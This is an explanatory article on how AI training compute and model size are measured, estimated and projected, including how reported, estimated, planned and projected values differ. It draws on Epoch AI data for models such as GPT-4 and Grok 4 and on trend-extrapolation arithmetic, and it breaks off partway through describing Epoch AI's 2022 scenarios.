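# Projections of future AI training compute and model size, and how to label them separately from observed data

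## What do training compute, model size and projection mean?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an AI model. Model size usually means the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Both have grown by large factors over the past decade, and researchers publish projections of their growth to 2030 or later. Regulators who set legal thresholds in units of compute want to know how many models will cross them. Power planners and investors need to estimate how many data centres will be built. People who forecast AI capabilities use compute because models trained with more of it have, so far, tended to perform better.

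### Training, tokens and FLOP

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its parameters determine how the tokens so far produce those probabilities. Before training, the parameters are more or less random, and so are the predictions. The training software goes through a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable next time. Repeating this over trillions of tokens makes the predictions good.

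Developers call this stage pre-training, and other stages follow it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents every stage for six models. The largest was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of longer and more carefully chosen material. In post-training, the last stage, the model attempts tasks such as searching or using software tools, and a program scores the results. Pre-training took most of the compute, so a single figure for training compute is often close to the figure for pre-training alone. Reports still need to state which stages a figure covers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a large public database of AI models, and its methods page, *Estimation*, puts fine-tuning (later training on narrower material) in a separate column.

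The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and multiplying that speed by running time gives FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 1e26 FLOP means a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Chips can do less precise arithmetic faster, but Epoch AI counts all operations equally regardless of precision, so two training runs with equal FLOP may have needed quite different amounts of chip time.

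### Six times parameters times tokens

For most language models there is a shortcut to the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which makes a prediction, takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP.

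Apertus, a Swiss model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The shortcut of multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens gives 6.3e24 FLOP. The model's developers, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), instead used a short program, published in *Apertus*, that adds up the operations layer by layer. It gives 6.74e24 FLOP, about 7% more. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the same passage. The compute needed for attention grows with the length of the passage as well as with the number of parameters, so the shortcut is less accurate for models trained on very long passages. At Apertus's passage length of 4,096 tokens, the error is small, and it hardly matters on a chart where models differ by factors of a hundred or a thousand.

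Researchers still treat the rule as standard. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies it to twelve small models and gets totals from 1.8e22 FLOP, for a model with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, up to 1.7e24 FLOP, for one with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. But the rule needs changing for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts. The model first writes the text it will learn from, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Often a second, frozen copy of the model reads the same text, which takes another 2. Training on the text then takes the usual 6. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses a multiplier of 10, or 8 where there is no second copy. The larger the share of compute used for reinforcement learning, the more the simple rule, applied only to pre-training tokens, will underestimate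 the total.

The developers of many frontier models (the largest or most capable of their time) publish neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens, so outsiders have to infer the training compute from hardware, running time or test scores.

### Active and total parameters

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only some of theirs. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. In most layers of the largest K2-Horizon model, the router picks 8 of 192 experts. The size of such a model can be given as total parameters or as active parameters, meaning those used for any one token, and compute depends on the active parameters.

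The K2-Horizon models show how much this matters. The last column below applies the rule to the pre-training tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Compute by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, dense | 32.2 billion | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2e24 FLOP |
| 36B-A4B, mixture of experts | 36.2 billion | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 6.1e23 FLOP |
| 375B-A23B, mixture of experts | 376.1 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1e24 FLOP |

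The first two models were trained on the same data and are about the same size in total, but the second took a seventh of the compute. Using the second model's total parameters in the formula would give a compute figure nearly eight times too high. At the end of pre-training, the second model scored only 1.2 to 3.7 points below the dense model on four standard tests. The third model is more than ten times as large as the first but took half as much compute, so ranking models by size can give the opposite order from ranking them by compute.

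Even a plain parameter count depends on what the developer includes. The counts in the table leave out the matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back. With those matrices included, the "32B" model has 34.8 billion parameters.

### Growth rates and logarithmic axes

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the step from 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude. The same growth in compute can be expressed as a yearly multiple, a doubling time or a number of orders of magnitude a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Dividing the logarithm of 2 by the logarithm of 5 and multiplying by 12 months gives a doubling time of 5.2 months. The base-ten logarithm of 5 is 0.7, so the same rate is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

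Training compute that grows fivefold each year is 25 times as large after two years and 125 times as large after three. Small differences in the growth rate compound too. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 4.6 to 6 months. Over five years, the slower rate would multiply compute by about 1,000 and the faster rate by nearly 7,800.

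Most compute charts use a logarithmic axis because the values vary too widely to read on an ordinary one. The same institute puts Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5e26 FLOP. On an ordinary axis tall enough for Grok 4, Apertus would sit about 1% of the way up, and a reader could not tell it from zero. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so evenly spaced gridlines mark 1e22, 1e23, 1e24 and so on. If the axis runs from 1e22 to 1e27, Apertus lands a little above the middle and Grok 4 near the top.

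Growth at a constant rate makes a straight line on a log-scale chart, and a steeper line means faster growth. The straight line makes it easy to extend a past trend into the future. Values between gridlines are easy to misread, however. The point halfway between 1e25 and 1e26 is about 3.2e25, though most people would guess 5.5e25. Doubling the compute raises a dot by less than a third of the distance between those two gridlines.

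### Projection, forecast, scenario, feasibility estimate

Suppose the largest training run uses 5e26 FLOP, and the compute used by the largest run grows fivefold each year. Two years later, the largest run would use 1.25e28 FLOP. That figure is a projection that follows from the starting point and the growth rate, and someone can calculate it without believing that the growth will last.

Demographers have long used "projection" this way. IPP's *Population projections*, a definition from a French public policy institute, gives the reasoning as "if such trends continue, then such a population will result". Climate scientists also use the word this way, because the future climate depends on what people decide to emit. NCCS's *Projection*, an entry that Switzerland's climate service took from a 2014 glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), describes projections as conditional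 on assumptions "that may or may not be realized", and distinguishes them from predictions for that reason.

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, not just what would happen if certain assumptions held. Ideally it includes a probability, such as a 70% chance that someone will have trained a model with more than 1e28 FLOP by a given date. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* says that a projection becomes a forecast or prediction once someone brands it "most likely". The numbers can be identical, but the author of a forecast also commits to them as the most likely outcome.

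In a 2022 note, Epoch AI extended seventy years of compute trends into the future and wrote, "we present projections, not predictions". The projections show what past trends would imply if naively carried forward, rather than a best overall guess about the future. Epoch also warned that they might not make good predictions, because the long improvement in chips could break down within a few decades. Quoting one of the numbers without its conditions presents it as a forecast, which Epoch declined to make.

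A scenario is one coherent and plausible picture of how things might go, and authors usually offer several. The 2022 note has three, in which the fast growth of recent years lasts about 8, 12 or 18 more years. These are not forecasts by themselves, but the note also weights them at 75%, 20% and 5%, based on its authors' best guesses, and combines them into one range. That range is closer to a forecast, so the two categories can overlap in practice.

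A feasibility estimate is an estimate of what someone could build or run within given limits. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest known AI data centre, with computing power equal to an estimated 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. One H100 can perform at most about 1e15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of that peak. If the whole site worked on a single model for 100 days at 40% of peak, it would perform about 5e27 FLOP, ten times the figure for Grok 4. This may not happen, because the owner might split the chips between several models or use most of them to serve customers.

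### Reported, estimated, planned, projected

Compute data can't be sorted into facts and projections by date alone, because many values for past models are guesses by outsiders and some future values are for buildings already under construction. Each value can be given one of four statuses.

A reported value comes from the developer, or from details that the developer has stated in full. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its model, gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Both Apertus totals also count as reported, even though they differ by 7%, because anyone can recompute them from published details. An estimated value also concerns something that has already happened, but outsiders inferred it from incomplete evidence, as with the figure of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4.

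A planned value describes something that a company has announced or begun to build but that is not yet operating. For example, Epoch AI expects Meta's planned Hyperion data centre to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. This figure is for the site and does not show how much compute a particular model will use. A projected value is based only on a trend or a forecasting model, such as the 2022 note's median of 10 to the power 28.67, or about 4.7e28 FLOP, for the largest training run of 2030.

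A value's status can change, for example from estimated to reported, and the number can change sharply with it. Before Moonshot AI released the Kimi K3 weights, the DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters. The company's own figure was about twice that. Since training compute scales with active parameters, a compute figure based on the estimate would have been too low by the same factor.

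The word "estimate" is confusing because people also use it for the future. The U.S. Census Bureau describes population projections as "estimates of the population for future dates", but a few lines later explains that estimates are for the past and present while projections rest on assumptions about the future. The second usage is better. When a past date has both an old projection and a newer estimate, which may differ, the bureau sensibly recommends the estimate unless the aim is to compare the figure with the rest of the projected series.

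Finally, a value needs an as-of date, the last date its author knew it to be correct. An undated Epoch AI summary lists a site in New Carlisle, equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips, as the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard lists Colossus 2 at more than twice that. The older summary also lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, which may no longer be true.

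## How much of the record of past models was measured, and how much was estimated?

Charts of training compute usually draw every past model as the same kind of dot, though the evidence behind the dots varies widely. Many of these charts use Epoch AI's database, which *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's research index, lists as updated on 24 November 2026. The database contains 3,731 models, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Only 1,429 of them (38%) have a value for training compute, while 2,377 (64%) have a parameter count. Models without a compute value never appear on a compute chart. Developers stated some of the compute values, and Epoch AI worked out the rest from whatever evidence it could find.

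### Four routes to a compute figure

When a developer states a model's total training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. It converts the figure where necessary, because some sources count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two. Developers of the largest models rarely state a total. Epoch AI's published list of models that it believes took at least 1e25 FLOP to train runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Only one of them, Inflection-2, has a total that came directly from its developer's announcement.

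If a developer describes a model and its training data but gives no training compute total, Epoch AI calculates it, usually as six times parameters times tokens. Seven of the 33 figures come from a parameter count and a dataset size, including 3.8e25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The result still counts as reported if the developer published both numbers in full.

Hardware offers another route:

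training compute ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run actually achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, which is why large runs reach only 30 to 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day, or any equivalent combination. A day has 86,400 seconds, and a V100 can perform up to 125e12 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation:

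2,500 × 86,400 × 125e12 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the chip-days. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and the 16-bit format, which it reasoned a large company would have used in 2020. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35e22 operations. Assumptions like these are the norm, because only 63 of the 3,731 models in the database have a value for the utilisation measure that Epoch AI favours. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

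When a model is well documented, the two methods of estimating its training compute agree well. Meta disclosed both the chip-hours and the training data for Llama 2 70B. In its notes on the model, Epoch AI calculates 7.7e23 FLOP from the hardware at 40% utilisation and 8.4e23 FLOP from the parameters and tokens, a difference of about 9%.

Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is what the training cost. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's compute from the known cost of training and the price a cloud company charged to rent chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic hinted that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI converted that into a range of 1.1e25 to 1e26 FLOP.

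### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can still estimate its training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses each curve to find the amount of compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median of those amounts as its estimate. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro this way.

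Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known training compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. The estimate for Qwen-2 was close, at 3.4e24 FLOP compared with a true value of 3e24, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24 FLOP, which is 4.6 times the true value of 1e24.

That test covers only models similar to those behind the curves. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so curves fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI declined to use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computation while answering. Their high scores come partly from that computation, so the curves would overestimate their training compute.

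Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores must be excluded from any analysis of whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because the estimates are derived from that relationship. For example, if a score of 80% corresponds to 2e25 FLOP on the fitted curve, a model that scores 80% and whose developer hasn't disclosed its compute is entered in the database at 2e25 FLOP. On a chart of scores against compute, its point falls exactly on the curve even if the developer actually used 5e24 FLOP. A few dozen such points would make the relationship look misleadingly tight. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these values from such analyses, and the database has a field for the estimation method so that users can identify them.

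### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives most models in the database one of three grades. According to its *Changelog*, it has defined these grades as 90% intervals since June 2024, meaning the true value should fall within the stated factor, in either direction, nine times out of ten. The last column below converts each factor into time, using Epoch AI's growth rate of 5x a year for frontier language models.

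| Grade | 90% range | Range around a value of 1e25 FLOP | Growth by the same factor takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | 3.3e24 to 3e25 | 8 months |
| Likely | within 10 times | 1e24 to 1e26 | 17 months |
| Speculative | within about 31 times | 3.2e23 to 3.1e26 | 26 months |

A point labeled Speculative could therefore sit where the trend was two years earlier or where it would be two years later, a total range of three orders of magnitude.

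Epoch AI grades a value "Confident" if the developer published it, but also if it is an estimate whose only guessed input was a utilisation between 30 and 50%, because an error in that guess changes the result little. Estimates with more ambiguity get a lower grade. For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week of training on one V100 but not the arithmetic format, which could change the result by a factor of four, so the estimate is graded "Likely". "Speculative" estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for things the developer never disclosed.

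Epoch AI gives each model a single grade for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain. A model with a published parameter count but a very uncertain compute estimate therefore gets the low grade for both. Epoch AI's interactive chart marks Speculative models with a small question mark, but anyone who downloads the data and draws a new chart has to add the marks again and can easily leave them out.

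### The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, appears on nearly every compute chart at about 2.1e25 FLOP, but OpenAI has never published the number. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, because the hardware and training time come from secondhand reports. An article in the AI newsletter Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, repeats the leaked figures of about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100's peak is about 312e12 FLOP per second, so at 30 to 50% utilisation the total is between 1.8e25 and 3.4e25 FLOP.

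That range spans less than a factor of two, but it holds only if the leak is right. Taken literally, the Speculative grade means the true value could be anywhere from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The upper end is higher than the estimate for Grok 4, a far more recent model, and few people would believe a value that high. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives the same figure a less pessimistic label, "Low-precision", which is the middle of the list's three labels.

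Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which rests on a leak, also affects its figures for other models. Inflection AI said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. But Inflection AI had reported 1e25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and Inflection-2.5 beats that model on a range of tests. Epoch AI decided that the newer model had probably used at least as much compute and entered 1e25.

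Grok 4's figure of 5e26 FLOP is a similar estimate. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3, assumed how far xAI had scaled up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. The estimate rests largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI warns are "often vague". For example, Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Nobody can convert that ratio to FLOP without knowing the amount used for Grok 3.

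The published numbers for Grok 4 don't quite agree either. An H100's peak is about 1e15 FLOP per second, so 246 million H100-hours at 30 to 50% utilisation would give between 2.7e26 and 4.4e26 FLOP. Reaching 5e26 would take 56% utilisation, unless xAI did part of the work in a faster, less precise number format. The 5e26 estimate is still reasonable, and the difference is small on a logarithmic axis. But the list of models above 1e25 FLOP has Grok 3 at 4.6e26, less than 10% below Grok 4, and the evidence is too weak to say with much confidence which run was larger.

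### Parameter counts

Parameter counts are more reliable when a developer releases a model's weights, which are its parameters, because anyone can count them. A count worked out from a detailed description of the model can be nearly as accurate. Epoch AI added up the parameters in each layer of the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, and got 210 million. The paper reports 213 million.

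Outsiders have to estimate the size of closed models from their price and speed. A larger model needs more arithmetic and memory traffic for each token, so it tends to be slower and cost more to run. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, December 2024) used this relationship to estimate the size of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most 55 for the intermediate GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil compared these figures with the estimated cost of running GPT-4 and smaller versions of it on Nvidia's H200 chips. A version about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 fitted best, which implies roughly 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion.

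Erdil thought this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. OpenAI has not confirmed the 1.8 trillion figure, and any error in it carries over directly to the GPT-4o estimate. A price also includes a profit margin that outsiders don't know.

The guess for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was looser still. The model ran at about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. A very efficient operator might have broken even at that speed and price with a model as large as GPT-4. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a healthy profit, which implied a much smaller model, and estimated around 400 billion parameters. Both models are now old, and the two guesses are mainly useful as history. Charts still need to show them as estimates because a later disclosure can change such a number substantially. Kimi K3's active parameters, for example, turned out to be about twice what outsiders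 had estimated.

### The record since 2025

Developers have disclosed less about the most recent models. Twelve of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list of training runs above 1e25 FLOP date from 2025, and none of the twelve has a compute total stated directly by its developer. The figures for two of them, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were computed from parameter count and dataset size. Meta was still training Behemoth when Epoch AI made its estimate. Five more, including GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates based on weaker evidence.

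The other five (GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generator Veo 3) have no figure. Epoch AI included them because they perform at least as well as models it already places at or near that scale, and because OpenAI and Google had the chips to train them. It also named 22 models that it thought were probably below 1e25 FLOP but could not rule out.

Recent models with full documentation are mostly much smaller than the largest models. The largest K2-Horizon model comes to 2.1e24 FLOP by the usual rule and Apertus to 6.7e24, while Grok 4's estimate is about 75 times Apertus's figure. Developers of the largest models keep this figure secret. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a public forecasting question about the first training run of 1e27 FLOP, notes that the exact compute of most frontier models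 is often proprietary and uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 as the current record.

The record for the largest known training run apparently did not change in 2026. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, and the summary links to survey data from July 2026, so it is at least that recent. At 5 times a year, the largest run should have grown from 5e26 to about 2.5e27 FLOP over that year. Either growth slowed sharply or somebody trained a larger model without disclosing it. The second explanation is easy to believe given how much companies are spending. Epoch AI's research index puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so it doesn't prove that a larger run took place.

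OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, but no training compute, parameter counts or token counts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such numbers as closely guarded trade secrets and reports finding none from other developers.

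Outsiders also can't confidently infer compute from loss, because better methods and better data lower the loss too. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much came from each. Models with the same loss may have used different amounts of compute, particularly if they were trained years apart. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss although almost three years separate them, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses.

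Estimates for whole companies fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers combined. A single training run can't use more than its developer's total, and may use far less. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that publish most of their models, had to disclose their spending on research compute when they went public. Epoch AI compared that spending with the published models and found that final training runs accounted for a minority of it.

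### How missing models distort a trend

Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models covers those that ranked in the top five by training compute when they were released. A model can't be ranked without a compute value, so a record-breaking model is left out if nobody can estimate its compute, and a smaller, better-documented model takes its place.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold every year, and a chart has one dot a year for six years. In the last two years the leading developers disclose nothing, so the dots for those years show the largest documented models instead, each a tenth the size of the true leader. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six values then gives growth of about 3 times a year instead of 5, only because the leading developers stopped disclosing.

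If the analyst had left the last two years blank, the fitted rate would have stayed at 5, which is correct in this example. But the analyst could not have known it was correct, because the same four dots would have given the same rate even if growth had stopped in those two years.

The record can also make the trend look steeper than it was, if outsiders mostly hear about record-sized runs. Companies have more commercial reason to publicize those runs than smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The largest runs of 2026 are undisclosed, so nobody outside the companies can say which of these errors is bigger.

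Charts that show only the record are especially sensitive to missing data. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates, month by month, up to August 2026. Such a chart looks the same whether no model set a record that month or the developer of a record-setting model didn't disclose its compute. Poleg warns that recent months may be revised as Epoch AI adds models. A single late addition could raise the line for several months.

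Many compute values were already unknown in October 2024, when Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 127 models known to exceed 1e23 FLOP and another 94 that probably did but whose compute it could not confirm. The unknown values now include those of many of the largest models, which have the most influence on a frontier trend. Epoch AI's growth rate of 5 times a year is an average over nearly seven years. The early years are better documented, and they could keep the average close to 5 even if the rate since mid-2025 had been quite different.

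## How does extending a past trend give a future compute figure?

Most published figures for the training compute of future models come from fitting a straight line to past models on a log-scale chart and extending it to future dates. The fitting step is called log-linear regression, and with only a few models it is simple enough to do by hand.

### Fitting a line and extending it

Three models are enough to show the steps. The values for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outsiders' estimates.

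| Model | Release | Training compute | Base-ten logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3e23 FLOP | 23.48 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 FLOP | 25.32 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 FLOP | 26.70 |

Start by taking the logarithm of each compute value, as in the last column. Then find the straight line that comes closest to the three points. The usual rule is least squares, which picks the line for which the squared vertical distances between points and line add up to the smallest total. Here that line is:

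log₁₀(training compute) = 23.247 + 0.6327 × (years since January 2020)

The slope, 0.6327, is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. Ten to the power 0.6327 is 4.3, so compute on this line grows by a factor of 4.3 a year. Extending the line to January 2030 means setting the time to 10 years. This gives a logarithm of 29.574, so the compute is about 3.7e29 FLOP.

Three points are far too few for a serious projection. Epoch AI's current estimate, based on far more models, is that training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), which amounts to about a 10,000-fold increase since 2020.

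Many projections take only the growth rate from the fitted line and apply it to the latest record. January 2030 is 4.5 years after Grok 4's release, so at 5 times a year the calculation is:

5e26 × 5^4.5 = 5e26 × 1,398 ≈ 7e29 FLOP

If training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year, the projection is about 2.6e29 FLOP. Growth by a factor of 6 each year gives about 1.6e30 FLOP, which is about six times as much.

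The starting value is uncertain too. If Grok 4's true compute is within a factor of three of the estimate, growth of 5 times a year gives a 2030 figure between 2.3e29 and 2.1e30 FLOP. An error in the starting value changes every projected figure by the same factor, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds each year. Over one year, the starting value is by far the larger source of error. By 2030 the two matter about equally, and after that the growth rate matters more.

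Pairing the lowest starting value with the slowest growth, and the highest with the fastest, gives a range from 8.5e28 to 4.8e30 FLOP. That range is too wide if the two errors are independent, because both are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. The standard way to combine independent errors is to express them as logarithms, add their squares and take the square root. This gives a range of roughly 1.6e29 to 2.8e30 FLOP, where the top is still about 17 times the bottom.

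### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval for a growth rate shows how precisely the data determine the slope of the fitted line. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI calculated these intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws models at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until it has a new dataset of the same size. It then fits a line to the new dataset and records the slope. It repeats this process a thousand times, and the middle 90% of the slopes form the 90% confidence interval.

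A prediction interval is a range for a future model, and it has to be wider because individual models don't sit on the line. For an ordinary regression, the textbook formulas for the two variances are:

variance of the line at date t = s² × [1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

variance of a new model at date t = s² × [1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

In these formulas, s is the typical distance of a model from the line in orders of magnitude, n is the number of models, tᵢ is the date of model i, and t̄ is the average date. The extra 1 in the second formula accounts for the scatter of individual models, which more data does not remove. The last term grows with distance from t̄, so both ranges widen further into the future.

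In an invented dataset, 60 models are spread evenly over ten years and scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. Five years after the last model, the 90% confidence interval for the line extends a factor of about 2.4 either way, while the 90% prediction interval for a new model extends a factor of about 8. A chart that shades only the confidence interval will greatly understate the uncertainty about a new model's compute.

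The real data are more scattered than in that example. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI repeatedly fitted the trend to 90% of its frontier models (those in the top ten by compute at release) and checked the line against the rest. The mean squared error was 0.74. If that is in base-ten logarithms, as the widths of the growth-rate intervals imply, the typical error is 0.86 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about seven. Excluding two unusual game-playing systems reduces it to a factor of about five. The line also describes a typical top-ten model, so the largest run of the year will usually be above it.

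Both intervals assume that the same straight line continues, which a close fit to past data can't confirm. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fits growth of 4.8 times a year with an R² of 0.91, meaning that the line accounts for 91% of the variation in the logarithms. Yet the article also uses that line to estimate when frontier models would need year-long training runs, after which growth may slow.

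### How the choice of data changes the rate

The analyst must also choose which models to include and where to start. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis tried several options on data up to May 2024. The last column below shows the result of applying each rate to Grok 4's estimated compute, as in the worked example.

| Models included | Start | Growth per year (90% interval) | Projected for January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
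| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1 times (3.7 to 4.6) | 2.9e29 FLOP |
| Top ten by compute | 2010 | 5.3 times (4.9 to 5.7) | 9.1e29 FLOP |
| Top ten, without AlphaGo outliers | 2018 | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) | 3.2e29 FLOP |
| Top ten, with AlphaGo outliers | 2018 | 3.3 times (2.8 to 4.1) | 1.1e29 FLOP |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5 times (7.4 to 12.2) | 1.3e31 FLOP |

The projections differ by a factor of more than 100, and most of the confidence intervals are too narrow to reflect this spread. Notable models are those that meet Epoch AI's criteria for importance, such as a highly cited paper or a record result. The outliers are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go. They used most of their compute to simulate games, and they used so much more than other models of their time that including them makes later growth look slower.

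The growth rate of 9.5 times a year in the bottom row is a poor basis for projections because it includes a period of catching up. Language models started out small and caught up with the largest models of other kinds around 2020. After that, growth among the top ten language models was about 5 times a year. Extending the faster rate to 2030 would wrongly assume that language models were still catching up.

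The length of the period used to measure past growth affects a projection much more than the size of the frontier group. When Epoch AI varied that group from the top 5 to the top 20, the growth rate since 2010 stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. For notable models released in the shorter period between February 2022 and May 2024, the central estimate was 4.4 times a year, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8. Over four and a half years, the two ends of that interval give results that differ by a factor of about 10,000. A longer period gives a more precise rate, but one that may miss recent changes.

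A single value can skew a trend fitted to a small, hand-picked dataset. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) fitted a line to twelve chosen models from 2012 to 2026 and found that training compute grew 3.5 times a year, but Sharma notes that a low value for the language model BERT-Large pulls the slope down. Extending that growth to 2035 gives 10^31.4 FLOP, about a fifth of the 10^32.1 FLOP given by a published rate of 4.2 times a year. Both projections start from an assumed 3e26 FLOP in 2026, which is less than the estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier. Starting from Grok 4 and growing at 5 times a year would give about 10^33.3 FLOP by the start of 2035, nearly a hundred times Sharma's lower figure.

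Missing data on recent models affects the starting point as well as the slope. If undisclosed models have kept to the trend since Grok 4, 7e29 FLOP remains the right extrapolation for January 2030. If the record has not risen since Grok 4 and growth of 5 times a year resumes in January 2027, the result is 6.3e28 FLOP, about an eleventh as much.

### Epoch AI's 2022 projection, step by step

A program can draw thousands of trend lines instead of one, each with different assumptions, as Epoch AI did in its 2022 note. Epoch AI started from two past growth rates. Since about 2010, training compute had doubled roughly every 6 months, growing by a factor of 4 each year. Before that, it had doubled roughly every 20 months, growing by a factor of about 1.5 each year, which is close to Moore's law, the long-run pace of improvement in chips. Epoch AI assumed that growth would eventually return to the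 slower rate, at an uncertain "reversion date".

Its three scenarios for that date depend on how quickly computing gets cheaper:

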